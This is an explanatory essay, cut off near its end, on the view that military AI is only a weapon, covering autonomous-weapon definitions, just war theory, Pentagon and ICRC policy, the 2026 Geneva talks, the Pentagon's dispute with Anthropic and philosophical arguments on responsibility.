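# The instrumentalist view that military AI is only a weapon wielded by its commanders

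## What does it mean to say that a military AI is only a weapon?

On the instrumentalist view, a military AI system, however sophisticated, is only a weapon, and every use of it is an act of the humans who field it. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself has much the same relationship to the officer who launches it as a shell has to a gunner. People usually conclude from this view that the machine has no duty to judge whether the war is just, and that responsibility for the war stays with political and military leaders.

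The claim that a weapon is only a tool of its user needs no defense for a rifle, but it does for weapons that pick their own targets, because soldiers used to do that. Governments mostly speak as instrumentalists. For example, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that such systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command.

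### Weapons that pick their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. The definition does not require AI and is broad enough to include missiles that home on radar signals, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines.

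A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, explained that the pilot of an ordinary armed drone sits at a computer far from the battlefield but still controls the lethal force, whereas an autonomous weapon can make the targeting decision itself. Human control is usually described in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, an operator decides on each shot. With a human on the loop, the operator supervises and can override the machine. With a human out of the loop, the weapon has no operator after launch. These categories blur in practice, since a machine that decides in nanoseconds may leave its supervisor little real chance to override it. Heyns pointed out that even when humans are out of the loop, they remain in a "wider loop", because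 they program the weapon's goals and decide whether to activate it.

Heyns warned that the word "autonomous", as used in robotics, means nothing like free will or moral agency. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and deserves praise or blame for what it does, and a radar-homing missile is plainly not one. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the more general point that responsibility implies autonomy but not the reverse, so a system can have a fair degree of technical autonomy without raising any question of its responsibility.

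It is not entirely clear how common these weapons are. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as "already a reality". But according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield when they issued a joint appeal in August 2026. Some of this difference probably comes from the broad definition, which covers both an anti-missile gun on a warship and a swarm that hunts infantry.

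### An invasion with a hundred drones

Suppose that the president of state A orders an unjust invasion of state B, which has attacked nobody, to take its territory. A general plans the campaign. Following the plan, a captain releases 100 autonomous drones, set to attack B's soldiers and military vehicles, into a marked zone on B's side of the border. One drone finds and kills one of B's soldiers. Another misidentifies an ambulance as a military vehicle and kills the civilian crew. Nobody on A's side chooses either target or watches either attack.

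The captain and the dead soldier are combatants, which means that they may take part in the fighting and the enemy may attack them. The ambulance crew are not combatants, and no one may attack them intentionally. Weapons are a separate category. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) counts as weapons only things designed specifically to inflict harm, so a butter knife is not a weapon even if somebody stabs you with it. He finds it self-evident that autonomous weapons are weapons. The law of war places its duties on persons. Under the principle of distinction, for instance, combatants must not "make civilians the object of attack" (quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, 2025). The captain can break that rule but a shell cannot, and the instrumentalist thinks a drone cannot either.

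Weapons are harder to distinguish from combatants than this suggests. A human soldier also selects and attacks targets without further input, so, as Lundgren and Wood observe, the standard definition read literally could cover soldiers. They restrict the term to "machine-based" systems because, they argue, treating a combatant as a weapon misrepresents the person's agency and responsibility. Agency, as they understand it, implies that one can take responsibility for genuine choices and that others can reasonably hold one responsible for them. If that is right, skill at finding targets has little to do with the difference between a soldier and a drone. A drone could outperform every infantryman in B's army and remain a weapon, because it cannot be responsible for what it does. Heyns, starting from the robot rather than the soldier, wrote that autonomous robots change who uses the weapons,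 so that "the distinction between weapons and warriors risks becoming blurred".

Two sets of principles apply to what A does. Jus ad bellum concerns when going to war is just, and jus in bello concerns how a war may be fought. The Open University's course text *The moral equality of combatants* (2016) lists six conditions for jus ad bellum: a legitimate authority makes the decision, the cause is just, the intention is right, the war does not create more harm than it averts, it has a prospect of success, and no promising alternative remains. It lists two for jus in bello, proportionate force and the immunity of non-combatants. A's invasion fails the ad bellum test because it lacks a just cause, if for no other reason. On the traditional view, whether the captain followed the in bello rules is an entirely separate question, and politicians must think about the first set of conditions and soldiers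 only about the second.

That division of labour rests on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. Michael Walzer, its best-known modern defender, argued in 1977 that soldiers on both sides are open to attack because they pose a lethal threat to each other. Other philosophers reply that soldiers have to judge the cause they fight for, and that those who fight for an unjust one have no such right to kill.

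### The four claims

It helps to take the instrumentalist view apart, since people who argue about it are often arguing about different pieces.

- Classification: a military AI is a means of warfare, which is the legal term for weapons and weapon systems as opposed to the persons who use them.
- Attribution: its uses are human acts. When it kills, the people who fielded it have killed.
- No judgment: the system owes no judgment about the justice of the war's cause.
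- Leadership: responsibility for the war stays with political and military leaders.

The example depends mainly on the claim about attribution, which is easy to misread unless one distinguishes between causing a harm, being responsible for it and deserving blame for it. Storms and drones both cause deaths. A person is responsible for a death if they must answer for it, by explaining it or making amends. They deserve blame only if they also did wrong, on purpose or through carelessness.

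Leveringhaus uses the case of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales to show that a state can answer for a harm it did not order. Bales left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage, and prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated the people affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems due but there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

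The instrumentalist would say of the first killing that the captain killed the soldier of B with a drone. On this view, it doesn't matter that the captain never chose that man and may never learn that he existed, because the same is true of an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions and hits whoever happens to be standing there. Leveringhaus distinguishes the large choice to send a machine against enemy combatants, which a human makes, from the small choice of which combatant to target, which the machine makes. He sees no moral difference between the small choice and the accident of where a shell lands.

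Identifying who killed the soldier doesn't settle whether the killing was wrong. If the moral equality of combatants holds, the captain did not wrong the soldier, and the injustice of his death comes from the president's decision to invade. If it does not hold, the captain wronged a man who was defending his country. An instrumentalist can accept either conclusion.

The ambulance is the harder case. Nobody in A's army meant to kill the crew, and the captain could truthfully say "I never attacked an ambulance". The instrumentalist answers that the captain released armed drones into that zone and that the deaths belong to that act, as they would if a shell had fallen short. On this view, the drone's error is a defect or limit of the weapon, and the drone is no more guilty than a faulty fuse. The remaining questions are about people. Did the captain know that ambulances were using the road?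 Had trials shown the drones mistaking ambulances for army trucks, and did the general keep the results from the captain? Leveringhaus argues that someone who releases a weapon with a known tendency to do unforeseen things imposes a risk on everyone in the area, and that doing so may be reasonable or reckless. He finds it counterintuitive to say that those who deployed the weapon bear no responsibility for the unforeseen damage.

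Suppose instead that everyone took proper care and the ambulance was destroyed through bad luck. An instrumentalist may then say that the captain, or state A, is responsible for the deaths but that nobody deserves blame for how the attack was carried out, as people already say about some accidents. (The president is still to blame for the invasion.) Critics think a responsibility gap opens here. Attribution also leaves largely open which humans should answer. Heyns listed the candidates: programmers, the firms that build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the system, and political leaders. "The people who field it" picks out the captain most naturally, since the captain is the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, but it doesn't settle whether the general who drew the zone should answer too.

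### Taking some claims and leaving others

A person can accept one of the four claims and reject the next. For example, someone might accept the classification claim, that the drones are weapons, but reject the attribution claim, arguing that the ambulance deaths are nobody's act because no programmer or officer could foresee everything such a machine will do.

One could also regard some future machine as a kind of soldier rather than a weapon and still hold its commander accountable for it, as an army can hold a commander accountable for crimes by human subordinates. The parallel is loose, because command responsibility, as Heyns describes it, applies to a commander who knew or should have known of a planned crime and failed to prevent it, or who did not punish it afterwards. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the commander committed the crime. The legal scholar Chengeta also treats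 it as a real question whether fully autonomous systems are weapons in the strict sense, for the purposes of the legal review that states must give every new weapon.

The other two claims do not obviously depend on the machine being a weapon. Believers in the moral equality of combatants already excuse human soldiers from judging their war, so they could excuse a robot soldier on the same terms. The leadership claim is older than AI, and it is in slight tension with attribution because it places responsibility on the president and the general rather than the captain. Anyone who thinks that the captain shares responsibility for the invasion by taking part in it will accept attribution and reject leadership.

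Versions of the view also differ in whether they cover only present machines or future ones too. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work, says that "only tools wielded by operators exist" today, and that the operator may be a better candidate for culpability than the tool. It then imagines a machine with something akin to moral agency, one that debates the merits of its actions, and asks why anybody except the machine should be responsible for what it does of its own accord. A reader can agree with all of this without being an instrumentalist in the full sense, because the full view applies to machines "however sophisticated". The claim about present machines is much easier to defend. Defenders of the full view must explain why no amount of sophistication would turn a weapon into something else.

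### What an instrumentalist need not believe

Calling the captain's drones weapons does not imply that they are lawful, since international law bans some weapons, such as blinding lasers and chemical shells. Nor does the view imply that releasing the drones was wise, or that they are safe to have around. The ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, and the captain is in exactly this position. Leveringhaus finds it self-evident that these systems are weapons and rejects the responsibility gap, but he still concludes that deploying them is, with few exceptions, morally reckless.

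Several of the strongest supporters of restrictions rely on instrumentalist premises. Heyns held that robots have no moral agency and cannot bear responsibility, and he asked states for national moratoria. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to government experts in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or proximity, and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under those two rules the captain could not have set the drones to hunt soldiers, and could have sent them only against objects like B's tanks and radars. The proposal restricts what states and officers may use, so it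 doesn't require seeing the drone as a wrongdoer.

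## Which laws and governments already treat military AI as a weapon?

Most official texts on autonomous weapons already take the instrumentalist view, classifying the machine as a weapon and assigning the duties to people. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual is the most explicit. Under the manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons, because an inanimate object cannot have obligations. A weapon may make factual determinations, such as whether an object is a tank, but people must determine whether attacking it would be lawful. If they cannot use the weapon lawfully, they must not use it.

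On this reading, the drone that destroyed the ambulance broke no rule, though the captain may have. The manual's brief reasoning depends on the weapon being inanimate. Someone who thinks a sophisticated enough machine could take on obligations will want an argument for why an inanimate one can't.

### Human judgment in Pentagon policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers design and development as well as use. As the Department of War summarises it, the people who design these systems must leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the people who authorize, direct or operate them must do so "with appropriate care and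 in accordance with the law of war".

According to an article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks, the directive's phrase about human judgment refers to the judgment people make when they authorize force, before the weapon goes out, so a human need not approve each shot. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The captain therefore exercised human judgment by releasing the drones into the marked zone, even though nobody watched what they did there. The directive also requires that the system has performed reliably under realistic conditions, so trials in which the drones confused ambulances with army trucks would be a serious obstacle. But the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgment is enough for a given weapon.

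A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the update as pending and asks for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS argues that treating a whole kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition. If the Pentagon adopted one, planning software could fall under rules written for missiles and drones.

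Some senators want the human role written into law, which a defense secretary cannot rewrite as he can a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished in June 2026, repeats the directive's phrase about human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Senator Mark Kelly put the same idea in the title of his own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

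### The Red Cross draws stricter conclusions

Like the Pentagon, the ICRC stated in a March 2026 position paper that autonomous weapon systems "are weapons". It said that existing prohibitions under international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of law that governs the conduct of war, therefore apply to them. The ICRC had already argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) that these rules are technology neutral, so they apply even though no treaty mentions autonomy.

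The ICRC sees classifying military AI as a weapon as a reason to restrict it. International humanitarian law prohibits any weapon that its users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit. Some systems use machine learning that lets their behaviour change after activation, so the user can't predict or explain what they will do. The ICRC argues that such a system may be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful no matter who used it or how carefully.

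*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disputes this. It argues that distinction mainly regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves, and that opponents who call autonomous weapons inherently unlawful misunderstand the principle. If the ICRC is right about the drones, nobody should have issued them, and the general and the procurement officials are at fault before the captain does anything. If *Bombs, Bots* is right, whether it was lawful to release the drones depends on the place and the day. It could be lawful on an empty plain and unlawful near a hospital. Both sides assume that the drone is a weapon and that the law governs the people who use it.

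### How states review a new weapon

The main practical result of calling something a weapon is that a state must check whether it is lawful before fielding it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its new weapons under its own policy.

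Suppose that state A's lawyers review the drones. They first check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers, and then whether the warhead causes unnecessary suffering. An ordinary explosive charge passes both tests, and autonomy hardly matters to either. It matters a great deal when they ask whether users can direct the drones at military objectives, because the answer depends on how the targeting software performs. The lawyers need trial results showing how often the drones mistake an ambulance for an army truck, at what distance, and in what weather.

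Since Article 36 mentions "some or all circumstances", the lawyers might conclude that the drones are lawful only where there is no civilian traffic. The general should then write that limit into the captain's orders, and a captain who ignores it has no excuse. The review thus deals with a defect in the machine by giving a person a duty, as an instrumentalist would want. It does not consider whether the war is just, so the lawyers would have to give the same answer if B were buying the drones to defend itself.

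One weakness of the procedure is that each state reviews its own weapons and no international body checks the result. Another is that a review covers the system as the lawyers saw it, so it may no longer apply if the software changes. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and to remove "blockers" in testing and certification. The memorandum concerns general AI models more than munitions, but if such a model came to steer weapons, reviewers would have little time to decide whether each monthly replacement is a new weapon.

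### Weapon or combatant?

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, whereas armies train soldiers, give them orders, and punish them if they commit crimes. In 2012 the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu asked which treatment suits an autonomous system, since a machine that makes its own targeting decisions seems to move from the category of weapons towards that of combatants.

The law of war assumes that whoever makes a targeting decision can understand the rules. If we call the drone a weapon, the decision-maker must be the captain, who never saw the ambulance. Calling it a combatant makes the drone the decision-maker, with duties it cannot understand and punishments that mean nothing to it. The other rules for combatants fit no better, since B's soldiers would have to accept the drone's surrender and hold it as a prisoner of war.

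In practice, military AI is classed as a weapon largely because the alternative is unworkable for present machines. That is weaker support than the full instrumentalist view needs, since it gives no reason to think that a machine that did understand the rules would still be a weapon. It also leaves room for a middle course, in which a state reviews a system as a weapon and tests its targeting as strictly as it tests a soldier's, without deciding what the system ultimately is.

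### What the Geneva talks produced

Governments have answered Liu's question, at least for diplomatic purposes. In 2019 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles that their expert group had drafted. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, a point that the ICRC's 2025 paper notes and the UN General Assembly repeated in 2023 and 2024. Humans must also retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.

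The principle on responsibility is narrower than the attribution claim, because it covers decisions to use a weapon and doesn't imply that everything the weapon then does is a human act. The advice against anthropomorphizing is a rule about how to talk. It can prevent muddled thinking, but it isn't evidence that no machine will ever resemble a soldier in the ways that matter. The principles are also political commitments, not a treaty.

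Many states want a treaty, but the Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not agree to start negotiating one. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called this a "significant achievement", though Nakamitsu acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month earlier.

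Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama defended stronger wording, proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability, according to an Associated Press report carried as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking such language. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent of binding commitments and says that Russian procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a text. These reports are fairly solid evidence of who opposed binding rules, but much weaker evidence of who changed a particular phrase on human control, because the final compromise came out of all-night negotiations.

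All three of these opponents had accepted the 2019 principles, so a government can hold that humans are responsible for these weapons and still resist a treaty that limits what those humans may do. The Red Cross stressed that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with its distinct trajectory. This challenges the instrumentalist's favourite comparison, the shell that hits whoever happens to be standing there.

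### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has applied similar reasoning to its suppliers. Anthropic, an American company, makes Claude, a general-purpose language model. Nobody designed Claude to inflict harm, so by Leveringhaus's definition it is not a weapon, but the US military has used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over whether a seller may restrict a military buyer's lawful use of its product.

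The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's contract terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In the January memorandum, Hegseth then extended the demand beyond Anthropic, directing the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts within 180 days.

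The department argues that the law already sets the limits and that elected leaders and their officers decide within them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. President Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The Justice Department also argued that unresolved restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and could disable systems during operations, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as calling the demand "a simple, common-sense request".

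Anthropic accepted much of this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle and allowed that they may prove critical to national defense, but he objected that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper guardrails don't exist. He also argued that some of the surveillance he feared is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

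Much of this is what any manufacturer might say about a product that is unsafe for a certain job. But Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. That is harder to fit into the instrumentalist view, because people don't compare artillery shells with troops in this way. An instrumentalist can reply that the comparison is about performance, and that a machine can do a soldier's job badly without being a soldier.

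The parties disagree most sharply about how much the word "lawful" rules out. If the law were complete, a seller's extra limits would look like meddling. But the Pentagon's own directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so a promise to use Claude lawfully rules out less than it seems to. The instrumentalist view doesn't settle the dispute in the department's favor either. If the people who field a weapon must answer for every use of it, the seller must still answer for selling it. Governments also attach conditions to the arms they export. One can accept all four claims and still take either side.

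After neither side gave way, Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

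The statute the appeals court applied covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority thus attributed Claude's refusals to humans, but to the developer that trained it and not to the people who field it.

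The dispute was still open in November 2026. On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so that it could cover any contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) describes a brief urging the full court to refuse. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that contractors that rely on Claude for government work face legal risk. On November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's blog post on the interview, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026),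 also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Who must obey the law, and who is to blame

All of these texts put the duty to obey the law of war on states and persons. No government, whether it supports or opposes a treaty, proposes giving a drone legal duties of its own. An officer in the captain's position therefore cannot defend an unlawful attack by saying that the machine chose the target.

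It is much less clear who is morally responsible when an attack goes wrong. If the captain took the care that such texts require and the ambulance crew died anyway, perhaps nobody broke the law. Whether anyone committed a crime would depend on what they intended or could have foreseen. The legal texts do not cover whether someone should still feel guilty, apologise or make amends to the families.

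These laws and policies also cannot show that machines are incapable of responsibility. Legal status is partly a matter of convenience, so the law can treat a company as a person without anyone believing that it has a conscience. Lawmakers could have good reasons to deny legal duties even to a machine that was a moral agent, for example to stop generals from using it to escape blame. Legal and moral responsibility can also differ for humans. The law holds a few leaders guilty of the crime of aggression when they launch an unjust war, but it permits a captain to fight in that war. Whether the captain does wrong by fighting is a moral question that the rules on autonomous weapons do not address.

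## Why regard a machine that picks its own targets as a tool?

Most people assume that a machine is a tool and that whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The philosopher David Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, calls this the instrumental theory of technology and describes it as the usual way of assigning responsibility for technology. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on Gunkel to state the rule for cars, refrigerators and guns. The operator is responsible when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer sometimes is when it doesn't. By that rule, the captain who sent 100 drones into state B is responsible for the dead soldier, and the company that built the drones might be responsible for the ambulance.

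Gunkel thinks that autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots all challenge the theory. He wrote that social robots are something between instruments and moral subjects. He deliberately left out weapons because, in 2017, he considered autonomous ones still somewhat speculative. His examples were AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after internet users taught it racism. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* goes further, claiming that the theory cannot apply to autonomous AI because there may be no human operator. That seems too hasty for weapons. Like the captain's drones, a landmine has nobody steering it, and people still blame whoever laid it.

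Unlike a mine, a drone sorts through possible targets and picks some of them. The question is whether this makes the captain less responsible for the killing. Michael Robillard, Alex Leveringhaus and Sebastian Köhler all argue that people remain responsible, but they disagree about what kind of thing the machine is.

### Can something decide without being responsible?

Many critics of autonomous weapons believe that the weapon makes its own targeting decisions, so the officer who launched it does not, but that the weapon cannot be responsible for those decisions. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that this combination is incoherent. He holds that the weapon either is a genuine agent or is not, and that people must accept what follows from whichever option they choose.

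Robillard considers both options in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. If the drone is a genuine agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons, then it is responsible for the ambulance in proportion to its autonomy, like any other agent in the chain of events. But it may also have rights and interests, so switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could seriously wrong it, a concern that few people who worry about a drone's decisions share.

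If the drone is not an agent, the decisions belong to the people who built and launched it. Each is responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure in war.

Nobody in A's army intended to hit an ambulance, which is awkward for this view. Robillard explains it by describing the weapon as a social institution in physical form. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures runs as software or as an office building full of workers. If state A replaced the drone's software with 500 clerks, one might check whether the object in the picture has wheels, another measure its length, a third compare its colour with a chart, and the last stamp the form "strike". No clerk would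 have chosen to attack an ambulance, but we would still ask who wrote the rules and who relied on them, rather than say that the building had made a decision of its own for which no human could answer. The newspaper essay *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* makes the same point by describing such weapons as proxies for "our own collective intentionality", and doubts that the complexity of learning machines gives them an agency of their own.

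Robillard's either/or is hard to deny, since anything either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not. But it doesn't show that deciding without responsibility is incoherent. A guard dog decides, in the ordinary sense of the word, whether to chase a stranger, and nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the choices of something like a dog leave the people who use it just as responsible as before. That may be true, but Robillard's office building example doesn't establish it, because the clerks are all people.

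He also concedes that he could be wrong about what these machines are, and that a learning algorithm might someday make decisions that were truly its own. He says such a machine would count as an agent. His position is therefore weaker than the full instrumentalist view.

### Who decided what counts as a target?

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), Leveringhaus argues that these weapons are best seen as executing targeting decisions made by their human programmers. On this account, the drone chose the ambulance only in the sense that a sieve chooses which stones to hold back. Programmers decided which features mark something as an army vehicle, and the drone searched for things with those features. This fits his claim that the "small choice" of a particular target matters no more morally than where a shell happens to land.

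The account works best when somebody has written down the features that identify a target. Köhler quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri's description of learning systems, which can use data to modify the procedure they follow instead of keeping to a fixed one written by a programmer. If engineers trained the drones on a million photographs, nobody decided what an army truck looks like, and perhaps nobody can say why the ambulance resembled one. But the engineers did decide that the drones should attack army trucks, and they chose the photographs and accepted some rate of error. So a learning weapon still carries out human decisions about what to attack, but the way it recognises a target depends much less on human decisions.

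Leveringhaus's account also fits poorly with the attribution claim, which attributes what the weapon does to the people who field it. His account points to the programmers, who may have finished their work years before the invasion, while the captain chose the road and the day. An instrumentalist who wants the captain to answer for the ambulance has to add that the captain adopts the programmers' decisions by releasing the drones, much as someone who signs a letter adopts what a secretary has drafted.

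Leveringhaus nevertheless objects to these weapons because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency, which he thinks we should resist. The two positions are compatible, since who made a decision is a separate question from who carries it out. A human soldier with the same orders might see that one of B's soldiers is running away, or looks about sixteen, and hold fire even though the law would permit the shot. The drone carries out the decision without giving anybody that chance. If this is what is lost, the loss is greatest where drones replace infantry and much smaller where they replace artillery, because a gunner ten miles away couldn't have seen the soldier either.

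### Attack dogs and self-driving cars

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, fills a gap in Robillard's argument. He grants that machines like the captain's drones are agents of a sort, but argues that they are still instruments.

Köhler relies on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system. The belief that there is beer in the fridge, for example, usually comes from seeing the beer and, together with wanting one, leads you to go to the fridge. On this theory an agent needs only states that represent how the world is, states that set how it should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. Köhler thinks that a Go program like AlphaGo Zero already qualifies, since it represents the board, aims to win and makes moves accordingly. The drone would qualify too, because it represents a vehicle on the road, aims to destroy army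 vehicles and attacks. Köhler calls such things "minimal agents". Like animals and children, his standard examples, they can act but lack the capacities that would make them responsible for what they do.

Köhler was replying to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that a person and a supervised machine act together, so that responsibility works as it does among partners. Nyholm compares them to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible, because the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. Köhler agrees that the adult is responsible but denies that the machine is a partner. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, each party must intend that the two of them do the thing, each must mean to fit their plans to the other's, and both must know all this. A self-driving car can take a passenger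 home without any intention about what the two of them do together. Likewise, a drone can destroy trucks without intending that it and the captain defeat state B.

Köhler thinks the right model is the use of something as an instrument, as when people use horses for travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to control pests. Norms already exist about who is responsible when this goes wrong. Someone who breeds and trains attack dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure the handler can control them, and warn buyers about the dangers. The handler must know the risks, protect bystanders and not make the dog more dangerous. Köhler applies these duties to the designers and users of AI, and makes them stricter because people have more control over a machine than over an animal. In the example, the drones' developers had a duty to test them properly and report the errors, and the captain had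 a duty to find out what kind of traffic used the road.

Köhler compares a dog with a machine that behaves randomly, when each has a five percent chance of hurting an innocent bystander. He sees no difference in the user's responsibility, which suggests that it doesn't matter whether the instrument is an agent. Robillard needed this premise, and it seems right, since a handler whose dog mauls a child can't escape responsibility by saying that the dog chose to attack.

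Köhler applies the same reasoning to unpredictability. He says that if nobody can predict what an armed robot will do when sent against enemy soldiers, then sending it is reckless, and whoever designs or uses it is responsible for the result. If the robot is reliable but occasionally fails, the user is like someone with a well-trained attack dog, and their responsibility depends on how large the risk was, how bad the outcome was and whether everyone took care. If the risk was low and everyone did what they should, he calls the harm an accident for which nobody is responsible.

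Köhler assumes that the machine has "supervised agency", meaning that it pursues a goal under rules while some authority can stop it or take control. Drones that the captain cannot recall once they cross the border don't clearly meet this description. But a handler who releases a dog that won't come back when called is more to blame than one who keeps hold of the leash. So supervision seems to affect how reckless the user is, not whether the thing is an instrument.

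The bank robbery example shows another limit of the argument. Köhler says the adult is responsible because the adult uses the child as an instrument, but the child has interests of its own and is not a tool. Using something as an instrument can therefore make the user responsible for what it does without making it a tool. This means the argument supports the attribution claim much better than the classification claim that military AI is a weapon. Köhler also considers only machines that exist or will exist soon, and leaves open whether some later AI could be a moral agent.

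### "Robots for killing"

If a drone is an instrument, we should be able to say that the captain kills people with it. Robert Sparrow, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they do. A later paper of his argues for banning them, but it also contains one of the clearest defences of describing the captain as the one who kills.

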